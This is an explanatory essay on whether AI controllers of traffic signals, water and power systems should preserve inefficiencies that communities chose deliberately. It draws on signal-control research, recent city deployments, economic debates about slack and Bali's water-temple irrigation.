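# Should AI infrastructure controllers preserve inefficiencies that communities chose deliberately?

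## What an infrastructure controller optimises and how local differences disappear

Infrastructure controllers are programs that operate shared equipment, such as traffic signals, the gates and valves of a water system, or thermostats that a power company can adjust remotely. Some use machine learning, but many older ones do not. Each controller adjusts its equipment to minimise or maximise a measured quantity, called its objective. Traffic signal controllers usually minimise delay, while a pumping station's controller may minimise the electricity bill and an irrigation scheme's may maximise the harvest.

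Local practice often differs from what would best meet a controller's objective. Some differences are accidents, such as a timer that nobody reset. Others are chosen inefficiencies, which a community knowingly accepts for the sake of something the objective leaves out. For example, a town may hold cars at red for longer than safety requires so that its older residents can cross without hurrying. A controller that minimises delay will shorten that red light unless its instructions prevent it.

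### One signal, from camera to green light

A controller has four parts: measurements, an objective, constraints and actions. Constraints are limits the controller must respect even when breaking them would improve the objective. At a traffic signal, they include the shortest permitted green and the pause between conflicting greens, and the actions are keeping the current green or switching to another. The US Federal Highway Administration's guidance page *Traffic Signal Timing & Operations Strategies* describes the job as distributing right-of-way and capacity, in the form of green time, among competing movements. Because conflicting movements can't have green at the same time, every timing plan makes some people wait for others.

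Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University installed Surtrac, a traffic-signal system, at nine intersections in Pittsburgh's East Liberty district in June 2012. The system is old, but its designers documented every step. *Coping with Real-World Challenges in Real-Time Urban Traffic Control* (Xie, Smith and colleagues, 2013) describes how video cameras watch zones at the stop line and further up the road, counting vehicles and recording how much of the time each zone is occupied. The controller predicts arrivals by assuming that a moving car keeps its speed, so a car 90 metres away travelling at 15 metres a second is due in six seconds. It also keeps a running estimate of the queue from arrivals and departures, and neighbouring signals send it forecasts of the traffic they are about to release.

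The program then groups vehicles travelling close together into "jobs", each with a vehicle count, an arrival time and a departure time, and searches for the order of jobs that minimises total delay for all vehicles within the timing and safety constraints. The signal starts to follow this schedule, sends neighbouring signals a forecast of incoming traffic, and keeps revising the schedule as new measurements arrive. In test drives, average travel times were 25% lower and waits 40% lower after the installation than before.

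A pedestrian enters this cycle by pressing a button, and the request stays open until the signal serves it. In the basic design, the program minimises a sum that includes only vehicles, so shortening a pedestrian's wait does not reduce it. Xie and colleagues recognised this gap and proposed limiting the average pedestrian wait, provided that this did not interrupt the major vehicle flows.

Much recent research uses a simpler rule called max-pressure, the subject of a review of 90 studies by Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*. At each update the controller reads the queues, computes a pressure for every possible green phase, and gives green to the phase with the highest. In its basic form the rule is:

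pressure of a phase = Σ (vehicles waiting − vehicles on the road ahead) × discharge rate

The sum covers every movement that the phase serves, and the count for the road ahead is weighted by the share of drivers who turn each way. If 12 cars are waiting to go north onto a road with 4 cars on it, and 7 are waiting to go east onto an empty one, the differences are 8 and 7, so north gets the green if both queues discharge at the same rate. Under certain assumptions, including that queues take up no space, the rule is proven to keep queues from growing without limit whenever some signal plan could serve the demand. The method came from radio networks, where it scheduled packets of data. Al Asif and colleagues note that pedestrians have no direct counterpart in those networks, and later researchers had to add them to the method.

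### Efficient by which measure

Efficiency is always relative to an objective. In November 2026, the Chinese map company Amap began running cloud-controlled signals at nearly 100 side-road junctions in Beijing. *北京のクラウド制御型信号機、最適な信号時間をスマートに算出* (2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, explains the timing using a 100-second cycle. If traffic divides equally between the two directions, each gets 50 seconds of green. If it divides 80 to 20, they get 80 and 20 seconds, and the junction is then at its most efficient.

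That holds for vehicles, but at many junctions people on foot cross the busy road while the quiet road has green, so the same change cuts their time to cross from 50 seconds to 20. Adding a minimum crossing time as a constraint would protect them up to a point. However, *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) notes that engineers usually calculate this minimum from an assumed walking speed, which often leaves slower people without enough time. The paper also cites a deployment of SCOOT, a widely used system that adjusts neighbouring signals gradually as traffic changes, in which pedestrian travel times improved by 30% and vehicle delays rose by 11%. Whether that made the junctions more efficient depends on how much weight one gives to the time of people on foot and people in vehicles.

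Designers have tried two ways to include pedestrians in max-pressure control. One adds a constraint that the signal must open a crossing once it has been closed for a set time. In simulations, a shorter limit cuts pedestrian delay substantially but increases vehicle delay and lowers throughput. The other adds waiting pedestrians to the pressure, scaled by a factor between 0 and 1. Al Asif and colleagues report that this version gave lower total delay per person than either the constraint or the vehicles-only rule, although the constraint could sustain more vehicle traffic when the time limit was long enough.

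### Two districts with the same traffic

A small calculation shows what happens when a controller's objective leaves out a community's preference. Districts A and B each have one signalled crossing on a road that carries 600 vehicles an hour. Vehicles arrive evenly and can leave at 1,800 an hour once the light is green. The signal repeats every 90 seconds, and safety rules require it to stop vehicles for at least 20 seconds each cycle so that people can cross. Residents of District A are content with 20 seconds. District B has a market on both sides of the road and many old residents, and people there want 40 seconds.

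While the light is red, the queue grows by one car every six seconds, and once the light turns green it shrinks by one every three. Holding vehicles for R seconds therefore causes R²/8 vehicle-seconds of delay in each cycle. When R is 20, the delay is 50 vehicle-seconds, or 3.3 seconds for each of the 15 vehicles. When R is 40, it is 200 vehicle-seconds, or 13.3 seconds each.

A controller that minimises total vehicle delay sets 20 seconds in both districts because their traffic is identical, and so are its measurements. District B's wish can appear in the data only as ten extra seconds of delay per driver, and the market and the old residents do not appear at all.

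The designers could add District B's wish as a constraint that R must be at least 40 there. Crossing time is then 40 seconds in District B and 20 in the other district, and the controller goes on optimising everything else. Alternatively, they could credit each second of crossing time in District B with 10 vehicle-seconds. The controller then minimises R²/8 − 10R, and the best R is again 40. The two methods agree only while traffic stays the same. At 900 vehicles an hour the delay becomes R²/4, and with the same credit the best R falls to 20, while the constraint still gives 40. A weighted preference has less effect as traffic grows, and some designs build this in. In one max-pressure variant that Al Asif and colleagues describe, bicycles and other non-motorised vehicles count towards the pressure at a reduced rate until the queue of motor vehicles passes 85% of a road's capacity, after which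 they are not counted.

### Unmeasured, averaged or corrected

A local difference can drop out of a controller's calculation in at least three ways. The simplest is that nobody measures it. In *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 papers on traffic signals that learn to coordinate by trial and error. Designers of these systems choose a reward, which is a score the program learns to increase. Only 2 of the 44 papers included road users other than vehicles in the reward, and the most common reward was vehicle queue length alone. Zhang and Nassir's team designed a system that penalises the number of people delayed, whether on foot, in cars or on public transport. In simulations of Melbourne traffic, it delayed fewer people than the methods they compared it with.

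Counting people would help District B if its only problem were that walkers had not been counted. It would not help if the district wanted its walkers to count for more than walkers elsewhere, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately treat every traveller equally. *A CASP-based Solution for Traffic Signal Optimisation* (2025) describes the field's general goal as minimising the average traffic delay for a region, and a local difference can disappear in that average. Suppose District B is one of 50 similar districts. Keeping its 40 seconds would raise the regional average from 3.3 seconds to 3.5, which hardly anyone would notice. The optimiser would still override the district's choice to save that fifth of a second, and officials who later read the regional average could not tell that the saving came from District B.

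The remaining way for a local difference to disappear is correction, where the controller detects the difference and treats it as a fault. Xie and colleagues list bus movements, commercial deliveries, construction work and pedestrian traffic together as sources of "uncertainties and disruptions". All of these can disrupt vehicle flow, though a shopkeeper might not think of a delivery as a disruption. Newer systems search for disruptions automatically. In Chaoyang, a district of Beijing, software agents have taken over signals at 62 junctions since June 2026. According to the Beijing Daily (北京日报) report *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026), one agent scans the network around the clock for more than 30 kinds of event, including congestion, and analyses their causes. A second draws up new timings and a third puts them into effect. If a long crossing phase caused a queue, this system would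 presumably identify the phase as the cause of a problem.

### What cities run in 2026

The best-known Beijing deployment is in Haidian district, where a large AI model sets the signals at 13 junctions in the Sidaokou area. It is the city's first use of such a model for signal control, according to *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026), a July report from 京报网, the Beijing Daily group's news site. *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), a June report in Beijing Daily (北京日报), reports that the model analyses traffic flow, queue lengths and congestion, can generate about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds, and lengthens a green by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction is congested. Vehicle speed rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%, according to the same report. An official described the change as one from cars watching the lights to lights watching the cars. The cameras register pedestrians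 as well as vehicles, but no pedestrian result accompanies the speed and congestion figures.

Shanghai works on a larger scale. By July 2026 its traffic police had AI systems at more than 1,200 junctions, on 15 road sections and in 5 core areas. 新华社's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, gives the outcome as average vehicle speed, which rose by 4.1% at the junctions, 14.3% on the road sections and 12% in the core areas. Near Changhai Hospital, the software traced a recurring jam to the hospital's full car park, which left drivers queueing in the road. The police then coordinated 20 junctions around the hospital, and average speed rose by 13.2% even though traffic had grown by 14.9%.

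West Allis, Wisconsin, announced on 18 September 2026 that it had installed an AI system at 12 intersections on Greenfield Avenue. The city expected rebuilding work on a nearby motorway to push traffic onto local streets, and it wanted to absorb that traffic without widening the road. Average vehicle delay fell from 23.6 seconds to 17.6, and drivers ran red lights 7.4% less often. The city estimated an economic benefit of $25.5 million over five years from savings in travel time, fuel, signal retiming and emissions. The results it listed do not include how long pedestrians wait to cross.

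Announcements like these are weak evidence about the software itself. Cities publicise what they are proud of, and any of these systems may include generous crossing times as constraints that nobody thought worth mentioning. The announcements do show what officials count as success, which is overwhelmingly the movement of vehicles. Cities can measure other outcomes when they want to. The July report from Beijing also covers a junction in Xicheng district that engineers rebuilt partly for cyclists, where the published results include a 30% fall in accidents and a 50% gain in the efficiency of non-motorised traffic.

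### Why this is a problem of alignment

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what people actually want from it. The controller in the two-district example has no technical fault. It minimised what its designers told it to minimise, but their instructions left out District B's reason for waiting, so better cameras or a larger model would only bring it to the same 20 seconds sooner.

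Traffic engineers know that somebody has to choose the objective. The FHWA guidance starts with an agency's goals and context, such as land use and the mix of users, before turning to objectives and measures. The US Transportation Research Board's *Signal Timing Manual* bases timing on users, their priorities and local operational objectives. Discussing a trial planned for a junction north of Brisbane, Mirjalili (2026) argues in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you* that the hard part is deciding whose time matters most, and that a city should settle its public goals before it turns to the technology.

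This is good advice for goals that a city can state in advance, such as safety outside a school. It helps less when the only record of a community's choice is a number in an old timing plan, entered by an engineer who has since retired. A crossing time that residents campaigned for looks the same in the delay records as one that a technician forgot to reset. A controller instructed to minimise delay would therefore remove the residents' choice along with the oversight, while one instructed to respect existing practice would keep the oversight too.

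## When an inefficiency is deliberate

A local practice is a chosen inefficiency if it serves the controller's objective less well than another available setting would, and the community knows roughly how large the loss is and accepts it for the sake of something the objective leaves out. The definition includes what the community knows and wants because that is what distinguishes a choice from an oversight.

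District B's crossing meets the definition. The ten extra seconds per driver add up to 100 minutes of drivers' time every hour. In return, the residents get an unhurried crossing, which the objective does not measure.

Other local differences can look the same in a controller's data:

| Kind | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Chance or error produces it, and it does not recur systematically | A canal gate opens an hour late one morning because the gatekeeper's van broke down |
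| Waste | It lasts, and its cost buys nothing that anyone affected wants | A signal still gives a long green to the entrance of a factory that closed years ago |
| Hidden function | It has a benefit that would count under the controller's own objective if somebody measured it fully | Waterworks staff close large valves slowly, which prevents pressure surges that burst pipes and add to running costs |
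| Imposed difference | It lasts, but the people living with it did not choose it | A hillside district has water for two hours a day because the utility never built it a larger main |
| Chosen inefficiency | A community knowingly accepts its cost for something the objective leaves out | District B holds traffic for 40 seconds so that people can cross without hurrying |

Better measurement can give a controller a reason to keep an inefficiency that has a hidden function, but not one that a community chose deliberately. A controller that minimises the waterworks' costs, for example, will close the valves slowly once it has data on burst pipes. The ritual calendar of Bali's water temples also turned out to have a hidden function. District B's crossing is a chosen inefficiency, so no amount of data on vehicles would lead a controller to preserve it.

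A single setting can also combine more than one kind of inefficiency. If the residents of District B asked for 35 seconds and an engineer rounded that up to 40, the extra five are closer to waste. A driver passing through from another district didn't choose any of the 40 seconds.

### Inefficiency by design in software

*Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018), a law review article, collects examples of digital systems that their designers slowed down on purpose. The stock exchange IEX routes all communication with traders through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. Without the coil, a very fast trader could notice one piece of a large order on one exchange and reach the other exchanges before the remaining pieces did. Phones that lock for longer after each wrong passcode follow the same principle. A forgetful owner has to wait a few seconds,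 but the delay makes systematic guessing impractical for a thief.

Ohm and Frankle use a computer scientist's definition of efficiency, the extent to which a system minimises time, energy, space or cost while correctly solving a given problem. A desirably inefficient system fails to minimise these for a "basic problem" because it also addresses a related "enhanced problem". IEX's basic problem is to exchange information with traders, and its enhanced problem is to do so while preventing unfair trading.

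Almost any compromise would fit that description, so Ohm and Frankle add a requirement. Success at the enhanced problem must depend on human judgment, values or discretion, whereas a mechanical test is enough for the basic one. This excludes the SUV, which burns more fuel than a small hybrid but carries more cargo. It also excludes heapsort, a method of sorting lists that can be slightly slower than quicksort but uses less memory. Each gives up one measurable resource for another, which they regard as a mere trade-off. By the same reasoning, a pumping station that uses extra electricity to reduce wear on its pumps would not qualify.

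A rule that a computer can check can still stand in for a value. Ohm and Frankle imagine an internet user in France who fears American surveillance and prefers a slow route that avoids the United States. A computer can check whether a message passed through an American server, but they count the detour as desirable inefficiency because the rule stands in for a judgment about surveillance. District B's 40-second red light works the same way. Any controller can check how long the light stayed red, but only the people crossing know whether they felt hurried.

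The boundary is less clear than the SUV example suggests. A family might buy the larger car so that a grandmother's wheelchair fits in the back, in which case litres of cargo space represent a value just as the slow route does. The requirement concerns the reason behind a trade-off, which makes it more useful for infrastructure, where the reason is usually the information the controller lacks.

### When a community makes the choice

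Ohm and Frankle restrict their definition to digital systems and treat speed bumps and stop signs as precursors. In their examples, the people who want the delay generally also design the system. IEX's designers understood both the basic and the enhanced problem, and they put the coil in the server room themselves. In District B, the residents know why they want 40 seconds, but someone else writes the objective, perhaps at a software company in another city. That person may be given the 40-second figure without the reason for it, or may be given neither.

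A community also includes people who disagree with its choices. High-frequency traders complained that IEX's delay was unfair, but they could still trade on other exchanges. A resident of District B who would prefer faster traffic has to use the same signals as everyone else there. Because the choice binds that resident too, it matters how the community made it, whereas an exchange that competes for customers can largely leave that question to the market.

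Time also affects the two cases differently. Ohm and Frankle observe that desirably inefficient systems tend to be tunable, so a designer who finds a delay too long can shorten it. But a community's reasons for a delay can disappear while the setting stays the same. If the market in District B closes and younger people move in, the signal will still hold traffic for 40 seconds, even though nobody there prefers that any more.

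### The economist's objection

Ohm and Frankle anticipated an economist's objection that what they call inefficiency is just the efficient solution to a problem with a different welfare function, meaning a different account of what counts as a good result. For example, once District B's objective includes a credit for crossing time, 20 seconds becomes the inefficient setting.

Part of their answer is that computer scientists can see a simpler problem with a faster solution, and are surprised when a good programmer passes it over. This describes engineers' reactions fairly, but an economist can accept it and still deny that anything was lost. The rest of their answer is the requirement about human values, which limits the examples to interesting ones but doesn't show that any of them is inefficient overall.

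Economists had already debated a similar question. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, argued that firms routinely get less than they could from the resources they already have, a shortfall he called X-inefficiency. Economists at the time focused on allocative inefficiency, in which monopolies or tariffs distort prices and send resources to the wrong uses, but the estimated losses were often no more than 0.1% of national income. Meanwhile, productivity missions from the International Labour Organization had often cut costs at individual firms by more than 25% through simple reorganisation. In Egypt, labour productivity at one oil refinery was for years nearly double that at another less than half a mile away. The weaker refinery began to improve rapidly under new managers with the same workforce.

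Leibenstein called this evidence "spotty" and acknowledged that the firms might not be typical. When members of the missions returned to some of the firms, for example in Pakistan, they found that the old methods and productivity had come back. Weak motivation could explain this, or the old methods may have suited people in some way that the accounts did not record.

George Stigler, a leading defender of standard price theory, replied in 1976. His central claim was that waste "will not become a useful concept until we have a theory of error" (quoted in Koskela, Ballard and Bølviken, *Waste*, 2023). In his view, producers always do the best they can with what they have. If one farm yields less than its neighbour, it lacks something the neighbour has, such as technical knowledge. Workers who work less hard have traded some output for leisure, so they produce a different mix of goods but are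 no less efficient. By this reasoning, District B produces both traffic movement and unhurried crossings, and has merely chosen more of the crossings.

Leibenstein (1978), in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, replied to Stigler that the shortfall is real and comes from incomplete contracts, freedom over how hard to work, and people who do not maximise at all. According to Freedman (2002), in *The xistence of definitional economics*, Leibenstein and Stigler had conflicting agendas and largely talked at cross purposes. More data did not settle the dispute. Frantz (2012), in *Letter to the Editor from Roger Frantz*, counted 92 studies up to 1996 whose results were consistent with X-efficiency, and more than 100 from 1997 to 2011, but conceded that a committed neoclassical economist could explain them all away. Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, considers Leibenstein's reply well reasoned and attributes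 Stigler's success with the profession to brilliance and bluster.

Either position causes trouble if an infrastructure operator applies it to every case. Treating every shortfall as slack will lead the operator to cut District B's crossing time, while assuming that every shortfall serves a purpose will leave the long green in place at the closed factory because resetting it is presumed not to be worthwhile. Koskela and colleagues object that Stigler considered only decisions, although much waste arises in carrying them out. They also point out that he defined waste in terms of market exchange, which leaves out households and governments, including the governments that own most traffic signals.

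### Rational inefficiency

Bogetoft and Hougaard proposed an intermediate position in 2003, which they called rational inefficiency. Asmild, Bogetoft and Hougaard (2013), in *Rationalising Inefficiency*, set out the model for a bank with many branches. Head office gains from profit, written π, and also from letting a branch use more staff than it strictly needs, which is slack, written s. For each branch it picks the feasible combination that maximises its utility, U(π, s). The slack in each type of staff is:

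s = (staff employed − staff in the cheapest adequate mix) ÷ staff employed

If a branch has ten tellers and the cheapest mix has eight, its teller slack is 0.2. Head office might want the extra two as a buffer for busy days, or as a benefit that keeps employees loyal and prevents burnout.

Asmild and colleagues argue that a model can find a lot of inefficiency and still be right, although many readers take Stigler to mean that such a model must be wrong. For example, eight tellers may be enough for a bank branch, and the bank may still prefer ten. If so, an evaluator who cuts every branch to the minimum number of tellers makes the bank worse off by its own standards.

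Asmild and colleagues tested the idea on 291 branches of a large Canadian bank, where competition was strong and head office monitored staffing closely. An earlier study of the same branches had found that a cheaper mix of staff could save about 17–23% of costs on average. Asmild and colleagues found that the slack was systematic, with relatively large overstaffing among supervisors, who can stand in for almost any other employee and have a strong bargaining position.

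Such a pattern is good evidence that the slack is not noise, but much weaker evidence that anyone chose it. Supervisors powerful enough to resist cuts could produce it even if head office wanted fewer of them, and Asmild and colleagues accept that their data cannot separate the possible explanations. The model also assumes that head office likes slack. *Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack* at least makes that assumption a matter of degree, by measuring what share of total cost such reasoning can justify. The model is harder to apply to a community because its decision-maker is head office. Slack that suits head office may not suit the branch, just as a city government may be content with a water schedule that the hillside district hates.

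### What the word still marks

The economist's objection is logically correct. If an objective includes everything people want, the setting that best serves it is efficient, and the term "chosen inefficiency" describes nothing. But the controller works from a written objective, which leaves out some of what District B's residents want. Calling the long red light a chosen inefficiency means that it scores poorly on the written objective and that residents want it anyway. An operator needs both facts to know that the controller will remove something people want.

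The obvious remedy is to write the real goal down, and often somebody should, but people don't always realise that there is anything to write. Hartzog's *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* discusses laws whose makers assumed enforcement would involve leniency and discretion. If a council sets a speed limit of 30 expecting the police to ignore anyone doing 32, a camera that fines every such driver enforces the written rule perfectly but punishes far more people than the council intended. The paper proposes preserving or increasing inefficiency in other parts of a system whenever automation removes it from one. The council could also rewrite the limit, but it would first have to notice that the old rule had depended on police leniency.

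Calling a community's practice an inefficiency implies that the written goal is the standard and the practice is a departure from it, which may put residents on the defensive. Someone in District B could reasonably reply that the inefficient signal is the one that makes an old woman run.

### Four conditions

Whether a practice is deliberate depends on four conditions. First, the community must know that the practice is inefficient. Residents of District B don't need to have calculated the 100 minutes an hour, but they should know that drivers wait noticeably longer. If they believed that the long red light caused no extra delay, they have not yet accepted that delay.

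The community must also have had a real alternative, meaning a different setting available on tolerable terms. The inefficiency must come from a decision or a settled practice. A council vote is the clearest kind of decision, but a habit can be enough if people keep it up and would object to losing it. Finally, the people who live with the practice now must still endorse it, which a vote from 1990 can't establish by itself.

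Each condition prevents a different mistake. If people had no real alternative, the practice is an imposed difference, even if they put up with it calmly. If the community never decided on it or settled into it, it may be noise. If the community no longer endorses it, it has probably become waste. If people never knew what they were giving up, nobody can classify it until they do. All four conditions are matters of degree, and they apply to the community as a whole, so a few dissenters do not make a choice accidental.

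### Sabbath electricity in Israel

Jewish law forbids many kinds of work on the Sabbath, which lasts from Friday evening to Saturday night. Most observant households in Israel still use electricity from the national grid that day, with lights left on or controlled by timers. Some ultra-Orthodox communities refuse to, because Jewish employees are working at the power stations. In parts of Bnei Brak, Jerusalem and other cities, these households buy their Sabbath electricity from neighbourhood diesel generators. The generators are noisy and polluting, and their electricity costs more than the grid supply that already reaches the same buildings.

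Under the four conditions, using these generators is about as deliberate as an inefficiency can be. Subscribers know the cost because they pay it on top of their ordinary electricity bill. They use the alternative, ordinary electricity, on the other six days. The practice follows rabbinical rulings that date from the middle of the twentieth century, and households continue to pay for it. Endorsement is the hardest condition to judge, since a family that cancelled its subscription might lose standing among its neighbours. The generators are an imposed difference for people nearby who do not share the belief but still hear the engines and breathe the exhaust.

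In 2023 the Israeli government approved a plan to supply such customers from batteries charged before the Sabbath begins, starting in Bnei Brak. The plan helps show that the community wants electricity that nobody broke the Sabbath to produce, and that diesel generators have been one expensive way to get it. If batteries that the community's rabbis accept can supply it more cheaply, the community will still need a separate supply but not the generators, so instructing an energy controller to protect the generators would be a mistake.

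### A custom nobody chose and a town without money

Suppose a village stops its water pumps from noon until two every day, and nobody remembers why. Solar power makes electricity cheap at midday, so a cost-minimising controller would run the pumps then. The stop might once have let the well refill, and if it still does, it has a hidden function. It might instead have let a pump attendant go home for lunch, and if he died 30 years ago, the stop is now waste. Or the villagers may like the two hours of quiet.

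The stop could be deliberate even though its origin is unknown, because a settled practice can take the place of a decision. But the villagers don't know what it adds to their bills. If somebody tells them and they keep the stop for the quiet, it becomes a chosen inefficiency from then on. Their answer would deserve more weight after they had tried a month without the stop, since people often defend an arrangement simply because they are used to it.

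A town that cannot afford to change presents the opposite problem. Its council knows that its old fixed-time signals cause long queues. Every year it discusses the queues and votes to keep the signals, because replacing them would use up the road budget. The minutes record both the awareness and the decision, but the council has no real alternative, so the queues are an imposed difference.

Money limits every choice to some extent, and a council that could pay for new signals by closing a library does have an alternative of sorts. A useful test is whether the town would keep the old signals if somebody offered to replace them for free. If it would accept the offer at once, it kept them only because it was short of money. If it would refuse because the old timings give people longer to cross, it values those crossing times, and the new signals should come with them already set.

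## Irrigation practices that looked wasteful and did unseen work

Rice farmers on the Indonesian island of Bali share the water that irrigates their terraces on volcanic slopes. For centuries they have left whole blocks of terraces empty at the same time, on dates they agree on at temples. In the 1970s, agricultural planners thought the empty land could carry another crop and told the farmers to plant as often as they could. Harvests rose briefly and then fell steeply, apparently because the empty weeks had been starving the pests.

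### How water temples set the planting dates

Farmers who share a source of water belong to a subak, an association that elects its leaders, makes its own rules and fines members who steal water. Subaks range from 4 hectares to more than 800 and have 50 to 400 farmers, according to *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* (Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside, 2017). Subaks on the same stretch of river share a regional temple, where their leaders meet to coordinate planting. The temple beside the crater lake of Mount Batur ranks above the regional temples, and its priests advise on when to start planting and arbitrate disputes.

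Lansing and Miller (2004), in *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback*, describe two neighbouring systems on the upper Petanu river. The Bayad weir, a barrier that diverts river water into a canal, supplies 100 hectares farmed by a single subak. A few kilometres downstream, the Manuaba weir supplies 350 hectares and ten subaks. Two temples there each serve a large block of terraces, and both congregations also belong to a larger temple for the whole system. Representatives of the ten subaks meet at the larger temple each year to choose a cropping pattern.

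Balinese rice farmers have to share water while controlling pests. Rice needs the most water at the start of a cycle, when farmers soak their dry fields, so the river cannot supply everyone if they all plant at once. But if they all plant at different times, insects and rats can move to a field where rice is still growing. When farmers harvest and rest a large enough area together, the pests lose their food and habitat. Lansing and Miller report pest losses of about 1% with synchronised harvests and more than 50% with continual cropping. Neighbouring subaks, the farmers' irrigation associations, usually compromise by planting together while other groups follow a different schedule.

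*Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways of planting that Balinese farmers have names for. Under *kerta masa* ("good timing"), farmers keep to an agreed schedule. Under *tulak sumur* ("reject the wellspring"), everyone plants at will, which favours those upstream. Farmers regard *tulak sumur* as rare and as a problem.

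### The programme of the 1970s

The Green Revolution brought fast-growing, high-yielding crops to much of Asia, along with the fertilisers and pesticides they needed. *Blind Beliefs in Bali* (Lansing and Puranam, 2021) reports that consultants from the Asian Development Bank recommended that Balinese farmers switch to the new rice and, because it ripened faster than the native kind, plant more often. In most regions the temple schedules had produced two harvests a year.

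Indonesia's agriculture ministry adopted both recommendations. It held competitions for the best harvests and strongly discouraged the temple schedules, and the government legally required double and triple cropping. The modernisation scheme cost $54 million, according to the US National Science Foundation's *Balinese Water Temples Withstand the Tests of Time and Technology*.

By 1977, farmers had planted the new rice on 70% of the terraces in south-central Bali. Harvests improved at first, but within about two years local officials were reporting "chaos in the water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations". The planners dismissed these reports as coincidence and recommended more pesticide, which made the pests worse. Breeders supplied a variety that resisted the brown planthopper, but a virus called tungro soon overwhelmed it. The next variety resisted tungro but succumbed to a fungus.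 Output fell sharply between 1982 and 1985, and in some areas pests took almost the entire crop. Farmers remember the period as *poso*, a time of hunger and failed harvests.

The farmers had asked the government to bring back the temple schedules, and officials had rebuked them for religious conservatism. In 1985 the public works department in Tabanan, Bali's largest rice-growing regency, attributed the pests to farmers having started to plant all year round where water was plentiful and without a common schedule where it was scarce. Harvests began to recover only when farmers returned to synchronised planting of their own accord. The bank conceded in its final evaluation that "the lack of appreciation of the merits of the traditional regime" had cost a great deal. Neither the department nor the bank had an obvious reason to flatter the temples, so their verdicts are more persuasive than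 an admirer's would be.

### Why an upstream farmer would share water

Lansing and Miller use a game between two farmers to explain why a farmer at the top of a canal, who can take water first, would accept a schedule that helps people below him. Each farmer can plant on one of two dates, and a full harvest counts as 1. If both plant on the same date, the downstream farmer loses a share δ of his harvest to water shortage. If they plant on different dates, each loses a share ρ to pests.

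| | Same date | Different dates |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream farmer's harvest | 1 | 1 − ρ |
| Downstream farmer's harvest | 1 − δ | 1 − ρ |

Suppose a full harvest is 1, water shortage reduces it by 0.3, and pests reduce it by 0.4. The downstream farmer gets 0.7 if he plants at the same time as his upstream neighbour and 0.6 if he does not, so both want the same date. They only need a way to choose it, and a temple meeting is enough. The meeting needs no power to enforce the decision because neither farmer gains by breaking it.

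Now suppose pests reduce each harvest by only 0.25 when the farmers plant on different dates. The downstream farmer then prefers a different date, which gives him 0.75 instead of 0.7, while the upstream farmer still wants the same one. With no agreement, each picks a date at random, and their combined harvest averages 1.6, down from 1.7 when pests were worse. Fewer pests can therefore mean less rice, because the downstream farmer no longer has a reason to plant when his neighbour does. The upstream farmer can restore that reason by giving up some water. If this lowers his own harvest by 0.1 and raises his neighbour's by the same amount, he harvests 0.9 and his neighbour 0.8, and both do better than on different dates.

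A survey of 150 farmers in ten subaks broadly supports this account. Farmers at the top of a subak worried about pests and water shortages roughly equally, while those lower down worried almost only about water. The difference was clearer among three pairs of neighbouring subaks, where the upstream members worried mainly about pests. Video recordings of meetings between subak leaders also show that planting was more synchronised in years of heavy pest damage and more fragmented when rain was short.

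### Lansing and Kremer's model of 172 subaks

The anthropologist Stephen Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer published a much more detailed model in 1993. It calculates the growth of each crop, the breeding and movement of pests, and water flows from rainfall, groundwater and irrigation, then uses these to predict the harvest of each of 172 subaks on the Oos and Petanu rivers. Lansing and Miller report a correlation of about 0.90 between predicted and actual yields over two harvests in 1989.

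Lansing and Kremer used the model to compare seven ways of managing the watershed, ranging from one cropping pattern for all 172 subaks to a separate pattern for each. A 1994 Boston Globe article, *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, gives the results. When every subak planted independently, pests eventually destroyed up to 100% of the crop, whereas a single schedule for everyone overwhelmed the water supply. Coordination at the intermediate scale of the temples gave the highest yields, with either traditional or Green Revolution rice.

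That last result separates the effect of the planting schedule from that of the new rice, so the planners could have introduced the rice and kept the old schedule. Still, many farmers had probably gone back to coordinated planting before the 1989 harvests, so the model's close fit to those harvests is better evidence for its account of normal years than for its forecast of what happens when all 172 subaks set their own schedules. The main evidence for that forecast is what happened after 1977.

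A second experiment tested whether the pattern could arise without a planner. Each subak started with a random schedule. After each simulated year, it compared its harvest with those of its four nearest neighbours and copied the schedule of the most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better. Over hundreds of runs, the schedules settled within ten years into patterns that matched those of the actual temple system. Harvests also rose and became more equal.

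When Lansing and Miller ran the model with low pest damage, little coordination emerged beyond adjacent fields. *Coordination in irrigation systems* (2006), a re-analysis of the original model, also found that self-organisation was sensitive to the pests' dynamics and to how the simulated farmers made decisions. Lansing's later statement to the Santa Fe Institute (2012) that in these simulations "it is almost impossible not to grow a water temple system" is therefore too strong.

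### The 2017 model and satellite images

Lansing and colleagues returned to the question with a simpler model, a square grid of 10,000 farms with four possible schedules. A farm's harvest is:

H = 5 − a ÷ (0.1 + p) − b × w

Here p is the share of nearby farms on the same schedule and w is the share of all farms on it. The middle term is the loss to pests, which shrinks as neighbours coordinate. The last term is the loss to water shortage, which grows as more farms across the region plant at once. The weights a and b set how serious each problem is.

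In one simulation, a is 0.5 and b is 9.6. If schedules are random, a quarter of a farm's neighbours and a quarter of all farms share its schedule, and its harvest is about 1.2. If all its neighbours share its schedule but three-quarters of the region does not, the harvest is about 2.1. If the entire region shares it, water losses alone exceed 5, the harvest before losses, so nothing is left. Harvests are therefore best when neighbours plant together and distant groups plant at other times.

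As before, the simulated farmers copied whichever neighbour had the best harvest, and average harvests came close to their maximum within about ten crops, or five years of double cropping. Copying the majority of neighbours worked nearly as well, but copying a random neighbour did worse. The finished patchwork had many small patches and a few large ones. Their sizes followed a power law, with patches above a given size roughly twice as common as patches above double that size.

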